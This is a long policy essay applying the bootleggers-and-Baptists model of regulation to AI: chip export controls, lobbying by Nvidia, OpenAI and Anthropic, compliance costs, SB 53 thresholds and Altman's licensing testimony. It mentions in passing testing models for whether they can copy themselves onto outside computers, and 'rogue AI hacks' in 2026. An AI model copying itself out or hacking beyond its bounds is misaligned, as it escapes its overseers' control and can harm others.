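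Nvidia had also played down smuggling. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesman accused it of telling "tall tales". On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether one customer, Megaspeed, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

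Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive that autumn. Senators of both parties were openly hostile. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might now have to bargain over limits on chip sales.

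Nvidia's argument fits the covert pattern, since the company that made the patriotic case also stood to gain. But supporters of chip controls make a patriotic case too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire argues for preserving the American lead in AI, which is the aim of the controls. People cite the need to beat China both to oppose state AI laws and to support stricter chip controls, and some companies gain from each argument. Anthropic, for example, has asked for tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

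The case fits Yandle's original story less closely. Nvidia resembles the owner of a legal bar who wants to open on Sundays. The smugglers most resemble the bootleggers, because they can charge more when the controls keep legal sellers away. Huawei also gains, because American law protects it from its strongest competitor in its home market.

The 2025 deals changed Nvidia's position, though. A company that wants a ban lifted for everyone is trying to escape a burden, but once officials decide which chips may go to which customers, permission becomes a favour they can grant to one company and refuse another. AMD obtained a similar arrangement for its own chip, so Nvidia's access was not exclusive, but both companies now depended on the administration's goodwill.

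### Safety as an argument against oversight

Besides making moral arguments about liberty and China, opponents of regulation can appeal to safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use the language of safety to avoid binding rules. The paper compares how companies describe a technique with its effect on the law. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users' messages and spares a company the expense of handing those messages to investigators.

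Yew and Judge's most relevant example is AI evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous abilities. Labs promise to add safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability, and present their tests as rigorous enough to detect when one does. When governments propose binding rules, the same labs stress that the science is young. Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies fund research to improve the tests, the research makes voluntary commitments look more credible, and legislators see less need for a law.

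The two claims could both be true. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own precautions but too unreliable to decide whether it has broken the law. Yew and Judge don't argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone. They show that safety language can serve a company's interest in lighter rules, but they don't show how often it has changed a legislator's mind.

The case of open source comes closer to showing industry influence. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was vital to innovation, and the final law exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exemptions in SB 1047. Independent programmers also wanted these exemptions, so Google's request may not have caused the result. But an open-source exemption favors companies that release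 their models openly over those that don't, and Yew and Judge note that a company can gain more by stretching the definition of open source. Meta called its Llama models open source, though critics disputed the label.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain regulation, whereas Yew and Judge use the company's words to illustrate how safety research can fend off regulation. A company could do both by supporting rules it can easily meet and resisting stricter ones.

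### Can the absence of a rule be a favour?

Opponents of AI regulation can fairly reply that resisting a burden is different from seeking a privilege. Yandle's bootleggers wanted the state to close their competitors, whereas a start-up that opposes a reporting law wants the state to leave it alone, which would leave its competitors alone too. Smith and Yandle's definition of a bootlegger is broad enough to cover the start-up, but it would also cover every firm that has ever opposed a tax, and a label that broad explains very little.

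Many opponents of AI regulation also have no product to protect. Thierer, the R Street analyst, proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024, before the largest companies took up the idea in Congress. People like him fit the model as the sincere Baptists it requires, but nothing in it justifies calling them bootleggers.

The big companies' support for the moratorium also counts against Andreessen's account of a cartel. If fixed compliance costs protect large labs from start-ups, those labs would be expected to defend the state laws. They may have supported the moratorium because the strictest state laws apply only above a coverage threshold, so the largest developers pay most of the cost and would gain most from repeal.

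Even so, a developer can profit at other people's expense when there is no rule. Suppose a precaution would cost the developer $50 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm to the public. Without a rule or effective liability, the developer can skip the precaution and keep the $50 million, while other people bear the harm. Stigler described interest groups using government to take money from others, and here a group gets a similar result by keeping government from acting. The gain may not last, because competitors can skip the precaution too and cut their prices. And if the precaution would prevent only $10 million of harm, the developer would be right to oppose a rule requiring it.

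Preemption goes further than the absence of a rule because it is a law that forbids states to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that much of the debate had confused the moratorium with ordinary preemption, although the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws and put no federal rules in their place. A developer that faces no rules today may face some next year, but the moratorium would have given it ten years without them, and investors would pay for that certainty. This is the strongest reason to call the moratorium a favour in something like Yandle's sense, although start-ups would have received it on the same terms as the largest labs.

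In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, which would have helped its American competitors as much as itself. It also asked for a ban on DeepSeek's models, which would have hurt a rival. OpenAI justified both requests by the need to stay ahead of China.

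## What the model implies about sincerity and coordination

Yandle's texts give very little support to three conclusions that people on every side of the AI debate draw from his model: that the labels "Baptist" and "bootlegger" establish whether someone is honest, that advocates and labs are plotting together, and that the danger they warn about is imaginary. Nobody can determine from the model, for example, whether OpenAI believed its own argument about China.

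### Sincere campaigners who never meet the bootleggers

The Sunday closing story depends on the churches' sincere objection to selling alcohol on the Sabbath. Their conviction made the law respectable, which the bootleggers could not have done themselves. R Street, which thinks AI safety rules are likely to serve the big companies, calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture. Yandle granted that even Altman, who stood to profit from licensing, might be acting altruistically.

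The model requires voters to believe the moral argument, but it doesn't strictly require the campaigners to believe it. Smith and Yandle's definition of a Baptist, quoted in Carolina Journal, refers to an "avowed higher moral purpose", and people can avow a purpose they don't hold. In the covert pattern, the company makes the moral case itself. But sincere campaigners are more useful to a bootlegger than insincere ones, because they work hard without pay and have no secret to leak.

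The two economists fault Baptists for carelessness. In Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Adam Smith says that the Baptists of the Prohibition era were "kind of oblivious" to the profits they were creating for bootleggers, and complains of the "bad work" that Baptists do by creating openings for cronyism. The complaint is fair when a campaigner has never asked who gains from a particular clause. The campaigner can address the complaint by finding out who gains and, if the answer is embarrassing, asking for a different clause.

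People can't conspire without knowing it, but the model can still apply to them. The summary of a lecture by Yandle describes groups "who would never meet together" but want the same outcome, as in the noncooperative pattern. A safety group that denies any contact with a lab therefore answers the charge of collusion, but doesn't show that the model is wrong about it. A friendship between an advocate and a lab executive is also weak evidence for the model, because it doesn't show whether they support the same rule or who would profit from it.

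Whether bootleggers and Baptists are in contact helps determine which of the four patterns applies. Smith said in an interview that the two groups were increasingly recognising each other and forming coalitions on purpose. A claim that this has happened in AI needs evidence, such as payments or jointly drafted amendments.

### Beliefs that happen to pay

Andreessen describes bootleggers as cynics, with some support from Yandle, who wrote in his 1999 article that they are "simply in it for the money". That is probably true of someone selling moonshine, but less obviously true of a company whose managers have spent years working on a danger and also sell a product that a new law would favour.

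In his tribute in Boudreaux and Meiners, Richard McKenzie recalls the economist Philip Wicksteed's point that markets work the same way whatever people's motives, whether someone builds electric cars to get rich or to save the planet. The same is true of rules that limit competition. A licence keeps newcomers out whether the company that already holds one fears AI or only competition. This suggests defining a "bootlegger" as any firm that backs a rule it would gain from, whatever the firm believes.

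The oil company BP is Yandle's best example of a firm whose stated belief matched its interest. In the Hoover Digest, he looked for bootleggers behind the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which 38 developed countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. BP had left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the treaty. BP's chief executive, John Browne, said that industry must play a "positive and responsible part in identifying solutions" to global warming. Yandle counted BP among the bootleggers because it expected the treaty to move customers from coal to oil and was investing more in solar power.

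BP would have left the coalition whether Browne meant every word or cared only about selling oil and solar panels, so we can't infer his motive from the departure. When Shell followed in June 1998, Friends of the Earth said the company had bowed to public pressure, while Yandle pointed out that Shell wanted to sell more natural gas, and neither could have settled the matter from the departure alone.

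Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested, and that nine in ten companies of either kind would support a rule that favours them. If the company supports the rule, the observer learns nothing about its sincerity, because both kinds are equally likely to do so. A legislator then adds a clause that would cost the company money and bring it no advantage. Suppose six in ten sincere companies would accept the clause, but only one in ten self-interested companies would. If this company accepts it, the chance that it is sincere rises from one in two to six in seven, or about 86 percent.

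In practice, it is hard to tell whether an action costs a company anything. In 1998 BP promised to cut its own emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, which looks like a sacrifice. But it reached the target about eight years early and reported that the savings on energy and wasted gas were worth some $650 million. A company that cared only about profit would have made the same cuts if it had known about the savings.

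BP's interest in the treaty was also less clear than Yandle's article suggests. In the 1999 retrospective, he wrote that petroleum could gain or lose market share under Kyoto, depending on what happened to coal and gas. If he wasn't sure that BP's main product would benefit, he had little basis for inferring BP's motive from the benefit. Likewise, anyone who says that an AI lab supports a law because the lab would profit from it has to show that the lab would in fact profit and that it would otherwise have opposed the law.

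### Real dangers have bootleggers too

The model explains why a rule has supporters, but not whether the harm behind the rule is real. Yandle kept these questions separate when he wrote about Kyoto. He wanted the United States to reject the treaty whether or not global warming was real. If it was an illusion, the money would be wasted, and if it was genuine, the treaty would make economies less able to adapt. He hoped that the fear would fade, but the evidence that people are warming the planet has become overwhelming. Enron was seeking tax credits for renewable energy, and ethanol producers were trying to keep their subsidy, on the basis of a danger that turned out to be real.

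Cigarettes are an even clearer case. Morriss (2008), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists*, describes how the American tobacco companies obtained a ban on their own television and radio advertising, which took effect in 1971. The ban saved them the money they had been spending on these ads, $200 million in 1969, most of which only moved smokers from one established brand to another. It also freed them from the anti-smoking messages that stations had been required to broadcast for free, and made it much harder to launch a new brand. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 5.7 percent between 1967 and 1970 but was back at its 1967 level by 1973.

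Morriss doesn't separate the ban's effect from everything else that affected smoking in those years. Still, the campaigners were right that cigarettes were dangerous, even though they may have been wrong about the ban. The industry's support for the ban was a good reason to examine it more closely, but not to think that smoking was safe.

R Street accepts that the potential for capture is separate from the severity of AI risk when it says that safety laws create openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". An opponent who shows only that OpenAI would profit from a safety law has not addressed whether AI is dangerous.

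### "Paid to be doomers"

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen reclassifies some of his Baptists as bootleggers. He first attributes the idea to "a cynic", who would say that anyone paid a salary or a grant to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger. Later he makes the argument himself, writing that there is now a whole profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat what they say accordingly.

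Classing people as bootleggers because they are paid to warn about AI departs from Yandle's model, in which a bootlegger profits from the rule itself because it removes competitors. A university researcher who warns about AI draws the same salary whether or not the legislature passes anything, and might have less to do if a law removed the danger. Baptist ministers also drew salaries, in part for preaching against drink, and Yandle did not class them as bootleggers.

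Some safety professionals would fit his definition of a bootlegger. The test is whether their income depends on the proposed rule. If a law required every large lab to hire an outside auditor, people who planned to sell audits would gain from it. Dan Hendrycks had this kind of interest when he held shares in a testing company.

If any payment were enough to make someone a bootlegger, Yandle himself would be one. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigs*, which he wrote with Adler, Meiners and a fourth author, criticises an alliance against e-cigarettes. According to a disclosure note, NJOY, a major e-cigarette producer, had paid the four for a study of the market but did not control the article's conclusions. The payment is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't by itself make them bootleggers.

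Morriss calls people who preach for money televangelists. His examples are the private lawyers who sued the tobacco companies on behalf of state governments in the 1990s and the attorneys general who hired them. One of the lawyers conceded, "It's all about the money." The terms they accepted also showed this motive. Under a 1997 deal, the companies would pay $10 billion at first and $15 billion a year afterwards, mostly by raising cigarette prices, and would get immunity from future private lawsuits. States would have to pass laws imposing payments on new cigarette makers too, so that none could undercut the old ones. Health campaigners who wanted to restructure the industry were furious and fought for tougher terms. Congress never approved the deal, but 46 states signed a similar settlement the next year.

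A televangelist, then, is someone who will give up the cause for money. An AI researcher would fit this description if, for example, they endorsed a weak law once it included funding for their institute. Andreessen names nobody who has done this. The groups that attacked Anthropic just before its share sale did roughly the opposite, since some of their money had come from the company's early investors.

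Still, Andreessen's argument contains a better one, which is that pay affects which beliefs a profession ends up with, even if nobody is lying. Yandle made a similar point about regulators in 1983, arguing that if lawyers and economists can raise their lifetime earnings by bringing cases against an industry, they will tend to bring them. They may well believe that each case is justified.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half think AI is extremely dangerous. If safety institutes hire 40 of the 50 who are worried and 10 of the 50 who aren't, 80 percent of their staff will be worried, even though the field is evenly divided and nobody has changed their mind. The job then reinforces the belief. Alarming results may bring in the next grant, and a researcher who stops worrying may have to give up a salary and a circle of friends.

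The number of alarmed people at safety institutes is weak evidence about the danger, just as the number of optimists at AI labs and venture capital firms is weak evidence of safety. The survey of conference authors that Alexander cites is better in this respect, because few respondents earned their living by warning about AI. Even the strongest selection effect is only a reason to give these headcounts less weight. It can't show that the worried researchers' arguments are wrong, and Andreessen himself says readers should judge those on their merits.

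Andreessen also suspects the motives of people who build and fund AI while warning against it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". On this view, a lab chief who talks about extinction is boasting about the product. That may sometimes be true, but the gain comes from publicity and would exist even if nobody had proposed a law. Andreessen advises watching what such people do and ignoring what they say, which is sensible as long as some possible actions would count in their favour.

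### A charge that cannot fail

Critics of the labs often say that a lab supporting a safety bill wants to shut out competitors, and that a lab opposing one is posturing and secretly pleased. A critic who accepts both readings can't learn anything about a lab's motives from its position on a bill.

Smith came close to this in the interview with Rick Reviews Books. When nobody can see a bootlegger, he said, "it doesn't mean they're not there", and the presence of a Baptist may be a sign of a hidden one. This is reasonable advice about where to look, since people who profit from a rule have reason to keep quiet. But it can't serve as evidence of a bootlegger, because it leads to the same conclusion whether or not anyone finds one. Andreessen rightly asks people who fear AI what would falsify their hypothesis, and he should have to answer the same question about bootleggers.

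The accusation of posturing can be tested, because it implies that a lab says one thing in public and another in private. Letters to legislators, proposed amendments and lobbying disclosures sometimes show what a company asked for when it didn't expect the public to see. If the private requests match the public ones, the accusation fails. The same records can test the claims of the labs' defenders, some of whom treat every endorsement as proof of good faith and every objection as a concern about a bill's wording.

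The model itself also makes claims that could turn out false. Lee's price-gouging laws already count against P4 outside AI. Within AI, these observations would count against the five predictions:

- P1: The frontier labs oppose binding safety rules in private as well as in public, and no regulated company of any size asks for them.
- P2: Labs that support a rule ask legislators to exempt small developers, or to set a performance standard in place of a licence.
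- P3: A lab backs a limit that would hurt it more than its competitors, such as a cap on the largest training runs when it is the company planning the largest one.
- P4: A legislature passes a safety law that the whole industry opposes, and the law survives for years. Repeated failures of bills that had both moral and commercial backers would also count.
- P5: Labs or campaigners prefer a collection of state laws even when Congress offers a national one that is equally strict, or campaigners lose interest in enforcing a law once it has passed.

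One such observation would not be enough, but repeated observations across several bills would be hard to dismiss if researchers had named the likely winners in advance. Otherwise, they could always find a gain afterwards. For example, they could explain a lab's support for a small-developer exemption as a way to win goodwill.

Evidence against the model would not prove that the labs meant well. A lab might back an expensive rule because doing so helps it hire safety-minded researchers or reassures corporate customers. Those reasons are selfish, but they don't depend on keeping competitors out of the market.

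## Which companies would profit from safety rules

A fair test of the model starts with identifying which companies would likely profit from a safety rule. That depends on what the rule requires, whom it covers and what each company sells.

### How a rule that costs money can raise profits

To see how a safety law could raise rivals' costs, suppose it costs every developer it covers $10 million a year, regardless of size. That is 2 percent of revenue for a firm earning $500 million and 0.02 percent for one earning $50 billion. A start-up with revenue below the coverage threshold, say $400 million, pays nothing.

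The large company is still $10 million poorer, and it comes out ahead only if the law changes what its rivals do. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the smaller firm has little reason to raise its prices. The large company is therefore relying on the smaller one to leave the market or stop growing. If the smaller firm leaves and the large company picks up $50 million of its sales at a 40 percent profit margin, the large company makes $20 million on the $10 million it spent. But a firm with a 10 percent margin would still have an 8 percent margin after paying the fixed cost and would probably stay in business, so the strategy works best against rivals that are already close to failing.

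With the threshold, the likely losers are mid-sized competitors, whereas Andreessen's story about a cartel is mostly about start-ups. A firm that grew from $395 million to $404 million in revenue would take in $9 million more but add $10 million in costs. It might limit its growth instead, or sell itself to the large company, which already pays the $10 million and might owe nothing extra. A lab that wanted to use the law against start-ups would ask for a low threshold or none at all.

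### Estimates of what compliance costs

Actual estimates of what reporting rules would cost are far below $10 million. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects several, including one from the US Commerce Department, which proposed under President Biden that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists use for lawyers, that is about $33,500 per company per year.

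The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that its figure was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed that a company would pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is only 0.16 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours for the first year, which is a rough check at best, and got answers from 280 to 1,140.

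California's privacy rules cost each business little but cover many more businesses. Economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University estimated for the state that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768. Changes to automated decision-making systems would cost $21,874 to $32,810. Up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply. Rinehart's preferred estimate of the cost of the automated-decision rule alone is $31 billion to $49 billion over ten years.

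A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality-management system if it had none, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. That expense would be noticeable for a start-up but negligible for a frontier lab.

All these figures are unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review that found one federal estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The figures also cover mainly paperwork and internal procedures. A rule could easily cost $10 million or more if it required extensive security work or delayed a product for months.

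### Gains and losses under four kinds of rule

The table shows how each kind of rule would probably affect each kind of company if frontier labs keep their best models closed and the reporting rule exempts small developers.

| | Licensing | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Liability | Limits on open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Gain if approved early | Small cost | Lose, because they can afford to pay damages | Gain |
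| Smaller developers | Lose if covered | Mostly exempt | Mixed | Lose free models to build on |
| Open-weight developers | Lose heavily | Small cost | Lose if responsible for what users do | Lose heavily |
| Cloud companies | Mixed | Little effect | Lose if courts blame hosts | Mixed |
| Chipmakers | Lose some buyers | Little effect | Small loss | Lose some buyers |
| Auditors and evaluators | Gain if a licence requires tests | Gain if the law requires outside checks | Gain from labs that want proof of care | Gain if release requires a test |

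The main cost of a licensing rule to an AI company is often what it spends while waiting for approval. If a newcomer spends $20 million a month and waits six months, it has spent $120 million before its first sale, while an established lab goes on selling the models it already has. But if every new model needs its own licence, officials can hold back the leading lab while its competitors catch up. An established lab that wanted protection from competitors would therefore prefer a licence that covers the whole company, or an exemption for models already on sale. Open-weight developers would do badly whether licences covered companies or individual models, because a regulator may want assurance that a developer can withdraw a dangerous model, and they can't recall files that thousands of people have downloaded.

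Cloud companies have interests on both sides. They would lose customers if fewer companies could train models, but Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Chipmakers want to sell to as many buyers as possible, which is also why Nvidia lobbied against export controls.

California, New York and Illinois require **safety frameworks and incident reports**, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These rules give a bootlegger little to gain. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and lets the state verify their claims, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. That is closer to a performance standard than to an order to install a particular device, such as a scrubber. A lab that already publishes its safety plans gains slightly when its competitors have to do the same.

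Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm earning $500 million and 0.002 percent for one earning $50 billion, so the flat maximum favors the biggest companies. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have tied penalties to the cost of a model's training computation, up to 10 percent for a first violation. But a $1 million fine is unlikely to drive any covered company out of business, so it would do little to help the biggest companies against their rivals.

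Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, but liability can favor them. Suppose two developers each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage. A developer with $50 billion in assets would pay an average of $10 million a year. A developer with $100 million in assets can lose only those assets, so it would pay an average of $100,000 a year, and the victims would bear the rest. Compulsory insurance would remove most of this advantage.

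Small firms have reason to worry about liability, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. Big labs also have an advantage in court if judges compare a developer's precautions with normal industry practice, which those labs do much to set. Open-weight developers have the most to fear from liability. Even so, a frontier lab would gain little from liability in general, though it might gain from a law that shielded any company following an approved standard.

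**Limits on open-weight release** would remove a cheap substitute for the labs' paid products. *Data Insights*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for ordinary work, a lab has about half a year to charge for an ability before customers can download a model with a comparable one. A law that lengthened that period could be worth billions of dollars to a lab with $50 billion in revenue.

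An American law would restrict American developers far more easily than Chinese ones. If businesses could still download DeepSeek's models, closed labs would still face most of the competition. To benefit fully, they would also need a ban on using foreign models, such as the one OpenAI requested against DeepSeek in 2025. Chipmakers would lose buyers who run open models on their own machines. Cloud companies would lose the business of hosting those models, but could recover part of the loss through their shares in closed labs.

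### Auditors and evaluators

Auditors are the most likely to profit from safety rules. SB 1047 would have required an annual audit by an outside firm, and SB 53 does not, so Californian auditors lost a potential market when the legislature adopted the narrower law. Auditors can also raise their rivals' costs. If the state accepts audits only from firms with a certain accreditation, the firms that have it can charge more.

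Evaluators that don't sell their services have more to gain from access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions. A legal right to inspect a lab and publish the results would make evaluators less dependent on the lab's permission, which would increase their influence but not necessarily their income.

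Evaluators can get work without a law requiring it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary arrangement, so evaluators would still benefit from a legal requirement.

### A rule that helps the lab and hurts its customer

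Companies can also profit from a rule at the expense of their business partners. In the game-theory model of Laufer and colleagues, the partners are the provider of a general-purpose AI model and an adapter that turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot.

The provider first brings the technology up to some level of safety, and the adapter can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, so in the simplest version the revenue equals the final level of safety. The companies agree beforehand how to divide that revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

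Without regulation, the two split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875. (The units are arbitrary.)

The regulator then requires the adapter, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's existing level of 0.50. The provider now knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 or leave the market, so it can do less and let the adapter make up the difference. It adds 0.245 and takes 87.75 percent of the revenue. Its payoff almost doubles, from 0.1875 to 0.36995, while the adapter's payoff falls to zero. The product's final safety level drops to 0.49.

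In the example, the companies choose the revenue split that gives the highest combined payoff, even if one of them gets all the revenue. An adapter would be unlikely to agree to work for nothing, but it does almost as badly under an equal split. The provider then adds no safety and keeps 0.245, while the adapter pays for all 0.49 of the safety and keeps only 0.0049. The unusual bargain therefore explains much of the provider's gain, but the rule backfires even without it.

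Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire like this whenever both companies get a share of the revenue and costs follow the same kind of formula. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have chosen without it. They also find that both companies would want a rule requiring 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the adapter, because safety would double to 1 and each company's payoff would rise to 0.25. Without the rule, each company would like the other to do more but can't trust it to keep a promise to do so. The law makes that promise binding.

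The model has only one provider, so it can't show whether a rule keeps new labs out. With several providers, an adapter could switch to one that offered a safer AI model, and each provider would have less power to push work onto its customers. The model also leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, which is the main reason for regulating catastrophic risks. Its numbers come from convenient formulas, with no data from real companies.

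Many start-ups adapt AI models that other companies develop. A weak safety standard that applied only to these adapters could move money from "Little Tech" to the largest labs. This possibility is a problem for a16z's principle that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave development alone. The firm might answer that it wants governments to punish harmful uses, which is different from setting a minimum level of safety.

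### Thresholds and more efficient training

SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers that meet two thresholds. As Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, a developer must have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

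A run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at 40 percent of its top speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, more than 170 times Wan's highest estimate of the cost of a year of reporting. The computation threshold therefore exempts most small developers even without the revenue test.

A threshold of 10^26 operations may also spare some very capable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, according to Future of Privacy Forum's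 *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

The law probably still applies to Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that the company's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to meet the law's computation test. But duties that apply to individual models would not cover its smaller ones.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations gives efficient labs an advantage that legislators may not have intended. Suppose two labs each earn $1 billion and sell equally capable models. One has better training methods and needs only 0.9 × 10^26 operations, while the other needs 3 × 10^26. If these are their largest models, only the second lab has to comply, although its model is no more dangerous. The threshold was meant to protect newcomers, but in this case it burdens the lab that is behind in research.

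Other thresholds have different weaknesses. Before New York amended its RAISE Act, the bill set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computation. As chips improve, that sum buys more operations, so larger models fall below the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations instead becomes cheaper to reach, so it covers smaller companies. The bill also covered some smaller models derived from large ones, which would have closed one way around the threshold. A revenue test on its own would cover both of the imaginary labs but miss a company that trains a powerful model before it has anything to sell.

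Legislators could also measure what a model can do. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lab couldn't avoid a limit on loss by using fewer operations. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model learns in later training, so a developer could add dangerous abilities without changing it.

Leaving companies out also reduces safety. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. A narrower law gives bootleggers less opportunity to profit, but it may also miss the accidents it was meant to reveal.

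### Do rules or scale keep newcomers out?

The cost of computing is a far larger obstacle than any reporting law for a company that wants to compete at the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. At this rate, the hypothetical $10 million law would cost Anthropic as much as a little over two hours of computing. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

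Some of this money goes to running models for paying customers, so not all of it is the price of entry, and a newcomer could start smaller. The cloud companies' even larger totals are a worse guide to that price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that they would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, but most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier models, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that a good model can cost less to train than outsiders thought. Still, a company that could raise even $1 billion to enter the market would not give up because of an $815,500 reporting bill.

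Economists disagree about whether scale counts as a barrier to entry. Stigler defined a barrier in 1968 as a cost that newcomers must pay and established firms do not. By that definition, neither expensive computing nor a reporting law that covers everyone is a barrier, but a licensing requirement that exempts existing companies is. Joe Bain had earlier counted anything that lets established firms keep prices high without attracting competitors, which can include scale.

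Investors can pay for computing, but they can't buy a licence that the government refuses to issue, so restrictive licensing could stop even a well-funded newcomer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that the largest labs were planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, but concluded from Anthropic's example that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Anthropic was already an established lab, so investors might be less generous to a newcomer.

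If few companies can afford to train a frontier model, the labs gain little from a reporting law that makes entry slightly more expensive, which also weakens the motive Andreessen attributes to them. High training costs protect the labs much less from open-weight developers, who can sell or give away a model that is half a year behind. Of the four kinds of rule, a frontier lab seeking protection would therefore have most reason to want limits on open-weight release, or a licence that open-weight developers could not obtain.

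## What the labs lobbied for in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing law. The large AI companies also lobbied on the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047, and in both cases most of them wanted less regulation.

### Altman's request for a licence

Sam Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman listed three measures when Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves onto outside computers. Independent auditors would check the results. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

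Altman also asked for lighter treatment of small developers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems a law should cover, Altman said it should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers. He said a threshold based on the amount of training computation would be easiest, but he preferred one based on ability, such as whether a model could help someone create a new biological agent. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023.

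Under P2, bootleggers press for details that burden entrants, so a request to spare small developers counts against that prediction. But the exemption would have done OpenAI little harm. A start-up would have needed a licence at about the point where its model could compete with OpenAI's best. And if licences applied only to future systems, OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 without one, much as the owner of an old power station could run it without a scrubber. However, someone who sincerely feared powerful AI might have asked for the same exemptions.

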